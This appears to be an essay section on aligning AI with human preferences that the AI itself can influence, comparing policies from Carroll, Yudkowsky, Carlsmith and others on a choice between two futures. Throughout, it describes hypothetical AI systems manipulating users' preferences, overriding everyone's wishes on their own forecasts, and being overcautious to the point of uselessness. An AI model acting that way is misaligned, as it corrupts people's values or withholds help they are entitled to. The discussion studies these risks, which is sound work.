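### When the AI shapes the answer

Wei Dai described a dilemma for any policy that relies on asking people. An AI would face many choices it could not settle alone, and it might not know how to ask Dai for help without corrupting his values. A very cautious AI might freeze or make a long series of poor but safe decisions, while a less cautious one might corrupt him despite trying hard not to. This is a practical problem, because there is evidence that even neutral conversations with AI move people's opinions.

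An AI may also have an incentive to change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) represents a person's preferences as a function that scores the AI's actions, and lets those actions change the function. In one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An AI trained to maximise her future satisfaction could learn that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits, and leave her truly satisfied with a life that would have horrified her at the start.

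Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences count over time, and three of them give different results for A and B. In the invented ratings from the example of Pettigrew's method, people today rate A at 7 and B at 3, people living in A rate it at 8, and people living in B rate it at 9. The plan covers 12 generations, starting with today's.

| Whose ratings count | Total for A | Total for B |
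|---|---|---|
| Today's people, for all 12 generations | 12 × 7 = 84 | 12 × 3 = 36 |
| Each generation, for its own time | 7 + 11 × 8 = 95 | 3 + 11 × 9 = 102 |
| The last generation, for all 12 | 12 × 8 = 96 | 12 × 9 = 108 |

Even if a rating of 9 meant the same thing to everyone, an AI could know every present and future rating and still not know which future to choose.

Each method has a danger. An AI that counts only today's ratings would hold later generations to values they may have outgrown. It could even make today's people unhappy. In another of the examples, an AI serves a man's greatest ambition, to be a poet, and pushes him into a life he then dislikes. An AI that counts later ratings can raise the total by making people easier to please, for instance by bringing up children in B to want very little.

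Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight methods either risk unwanted influence or make the AI too cautious to be useful. Their examples are simple and assume that the AI knows everyone's preferences, so real cases should be harder. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose wants are changing.

### Following what people would want on reflection

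An AI could try to avoid the story's influence on people's answers by working out what they would want if they understood more. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants a diamond and asks for one of two boxes because he wrongly believes it contains the diamond. Giving him that box would not help him.

Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should begin from humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. Roughly, this is what people would agree in wanting if they knew more, could think faster, had become more like the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. He used three measures to judge how far an AI could rely on such a prediction:

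- Spread is how unpredictable the result is. A woman might come to favour A or B depending on which friends she makes.
- Muddle is how far the result contradicts itself. She might want to leave whichever future she got.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now.

In his scheme, all three weaken the AI's reasons to act more than they weaken its reasons to hold back. Suppose people's distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. The AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists. If the prediction becomes too chaotic, the AI should leave the problem open, call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess. Yudkowsky meant the scheme as a way to ask humanity what it wants, not as a final plan, and he said that he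 might abandon it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that idealising a person's values leads to a single endpoint. He is drawn to the view that what a person should value depends on what an idealised version of her would value. But he imagines a fully informed version of himself, who might need a brain the size of a galaxy, wanting to fill the world with patterns of light that he cannot understand and warning him that a world of happy puppies would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith cannot tell whether this self has seen something precious or gone wrong. On the view he is examining, no separate fact could settle the matter, because the idealised self's judgment is what makes something valuable.

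Idealising the same person in different ways could also give her different values. The result could depend on the order in which she reads books, or on whether she tries a machine that produces bliss, since people who spend time in one might come to think bliss the highest good. An AI would likewise have to decide whether a respondent's idealised self should live in B before judging it, and living there might change what she cares about.

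People could choose the method of idealisation themselves, but they may disagree about it, and they would have no way to find out if they had chosen badly. The AI could instead use the method that their idealised selves would endorse, but that is circular, because a method that turned people into fanatics would also produce people who approved of it.

A defender can reply that the endpoints may still have much in common. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his possible idealised selves would want to fill the universe with helium. An AI could act where nearly all the endpoints agree and leave everything else open, much as Yudkowsky suggested. This would help the AI avoid disasters, but it probably wouldn't settle the choice between A and B. The AI would also be acting on its own forecast of what people's wiser selves would want, and could do so against the wishes of everyone alive.

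### Acting only on what survives every way of asking

Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, the AI would rank neither A nor B above the other for anyone whose answer depends on the story. Most people said after either story that people should be able to leave a simulation, so the AI could still act on that judgment.

Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter rule for preferences that the AI can change. The AI may act only if the expected result is at least as good as that of doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person could come to have. This rule is attractive because no version of the person would expect to be worse off, so the AI does not have to decide which version has authority.

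An AI following this policy would also prefer steps that people can reverse. It could support drugs that slow ageing, or small communities whose members live mostly in simulated surroundings and can leave. *Constructive Alignment* similarly recommends that the less certain an AI is about what people want, the more it should protect their ability to shape their own future.

The strongest objection is that the policy favours whatever already exists. If people already lived in B, the same caution would protect B. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an AI could turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist who would then be glad of the change. Their rule permits the AI only to do nothing, which seems right. But the rule gives the same result when they keep the numbers and change the story so that the influence seems good.

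People would also die during a delay. If ten billion people live for 80 years on average, about 125 million die each year, many of them from diseases of old age. An AI that waited 30 years would let almost four billion people die, and some of them might have lived on in B.

The example from the off-switch game shows when waiting is worthwhile. Choosing B at once had an expected value of 2 units, and deferring to a judgment that is right with probability p had an expected value of 10p − 4. If waiting for that judgment reduces the value of deferring by 1 unit, deferring is better only when p is above 0.7. If waiting reduces it by 4 units, deferring to even a perfect judgment is no better than choosing B at once.

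Waiting therefore makes sense only if people learn something in the meantime, for example from reports by people who grew up in the trial communities.

A defender of caution can reply that the two mistakes are unequal, because people can still build B after 30 more years of A but may never be able to return from B to A. That is a good reason to wait for a while, but waiting is also irreversible for the people who die in the meantime.

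### Asking how to decide

An AI could ask people about procedures instead of whole worlds, for example who may commit later generations to a way of life, which choices must stay open, and what nobody may do. People already have experience with elections, juries, consent and rights, and they can answer such questions without picturing daily life in an unfamiliar future. Yudkowsky imagined something similar. He thought that in a good future humanity would choose a small set of background rules that everyone could understand, instead of having an AI optimise every detail of people's lives. He counted ageing among today's background rules and said he would prefer the opposite.

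However, whoever sets the procedure may decide the outcome by choosing the voting threshold and which story people read. If half the population reads each story, about 55% will favour B, which is enough under simple majority rule but not if a permanent change needs two-thirds. If everyone reads about the dinner, 69% will favour B, which is enough under either rule.

People may also disagree about the procedure. Carlsmith compares this to a group that cannot agree on a voting system and is told to choose one by voting under the best system. Yudkowsky noticed that a rule requiring compromise is almost impossible to remove if removing it also requires compromise. Familiar procedures can also fail in a very different world. One vote per person would not work in B if its people could copy themselves, as in Shah's example.

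There seems to be no direct evidence that answers about procedures are steadier than answers about whole futures, and the nearest evidence is mixed. Support for a pause in AI development barely changed when the question was reworded, but Republican support for online voter registration rose during a deliberative poll and then partly fell back. Researchers could ask the same people both kinds of question after each story and again a month later. Until someone does this, the case for procedures depends on the plausible idea that familiarity makes answers steadier.

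Supporters can reply that people do not need to agree on an ideal procedure first, because they can start with existing institutions and change them under their own rules. This avoids an endless argument about how to decide, but those institutions represent the living and give no vote to people born 300 years from now.

### Giving up preferences as the target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI should meet standards that suit its social role, agreed on by the people it affects, rather than try to satisfy preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see a preference as only evidence of the values behind it, and note that it can be incomplete or change. They think AI systems are already held to such standards to some extent, since raters who judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless are applying a standard rather than saying what they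 personally want.

One proposal is that an AI serving one person should follow the ideal of a good assistant. This assistant accepts that some choices are hard and that some options may not be comparable. It helps the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which option is better. It leaves room for her values to grow without manipulating them, and it may refuse to help her harm others.

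They also reject the idea of one powerful AI that maximises the combined preferences of humanity. The main theoretical argument for such an AI comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that everyone's preferences are consistent enough to be written as a utility function, a numerical score for each outcome. Suppose too that the AI's preferences are equally consistent, and that it prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Then its own utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

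U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The theorem does not apply to someone who has firm convictions about death and friendship but no ranking of A and B, because she has no complete utility function to add. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that no single planner could do the computation, and that building one would concentrate power dangerously. They would rather have many AI systems, each following norms agreed for its own use. These norms can protect minorities. For example, copyright holders might have a veto over an AI that copies their stories, even if most users would enjoy the copies.

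On this view, an AI that chooses between A and B for everyone has already gone beyond any role people have agreed to give it.

One objection is that people may construct their agreement to a norm as readily as they construct a preference. Supporters can answer that roles such as doctor and trustee have long histories, and people can watch an AI perform a role and revise its norms. A harder objection is that someone still has to deal with A and B. If millions of AI assistants each served their users well, society might drift into B without anyone choosing it.

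The 2026 proposal in *Constructive Alignment* deals with drift more directly, by governing how preferences form. An AI could pursue people's wellbeing only within five limits:

- It may not cause too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
- The person must be able to endorse what happened when she looks back on it.
- The AI may not move her preferences too far from where they would otherwise have gone.
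- It may not make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it must keep her options open.

The limit on influence has two parts, a ceiling on the gap at any one time and a budget for the sum of the yearly gaps. The gap is the difference between actual support for B and what support would have been without the AI's influence. Suppose the budget is 300 points over 300 years. The AI could stay within it by keeping support one point too high throughout, or 30 points too high for ten years, during which people could vote to build B. A ceiling of two points would rule out the 30-point gap.

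To apply either part, someone has to know what people would have wanted without the AI's influence. One reply in the online discussion *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?* points out that this gets harder the longer people and AIs live together. *Constructive Alignment* allows other baselines, such as a human tutor when assessing an AI tutor. It admits that a baseline without intervention does not suit people whose preferences come from addiction or discrimination, and it does not say how large any of the limits should be.

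Requiring that people endorse the result in retrospect would do little to prevent B, because people raised in B might endorse it wholeheartedly. Preventing B would then depend mostly on the limit on influence.

### What each policy would do about A and B

The table applies the five policies to the survey with the two stories, assuming that half the population reads each one.

| Policy | What the AI does at the first stage | What would lead it to build B |
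|---|---|---|
| Follow current judgments | Starts building B, with 55% in favour | A majority in the latest survey |
| Follow idealised preferences | Leaves the choice open and blocks steps that people would predictably regret | Strong agreement among people's predicted wiser selves, for reasons that people today could follow |
| Act on what survives every way of asking | Supports slower ageing and trial communities that members can leave | A preference for B after every fair description |
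| Ask about procedures | Asks who may make a permanent change, and by what majority | A vote under rules that people accepted beforehand |
| Follow agreed norms and limit influence | Explains both futures, refuses to choose for everyone and tracks its own effect on opinion | A decision by people and their institutions, with the AI's influence kept within its limits |

The nine in ten who want every simulation to have an exit could shape B under any of the five policies if the AI asked about exits separately. But only an AI that follows current judgments would start building B now, and it would have stayed with A if everyone had read about the child and the simulated sea. Under the other four policies, people would go on living and ageing as they do in A while the AI waited, asked or advised. These policies therefore favour A, and they favour it more the longer the AI takes to decide.
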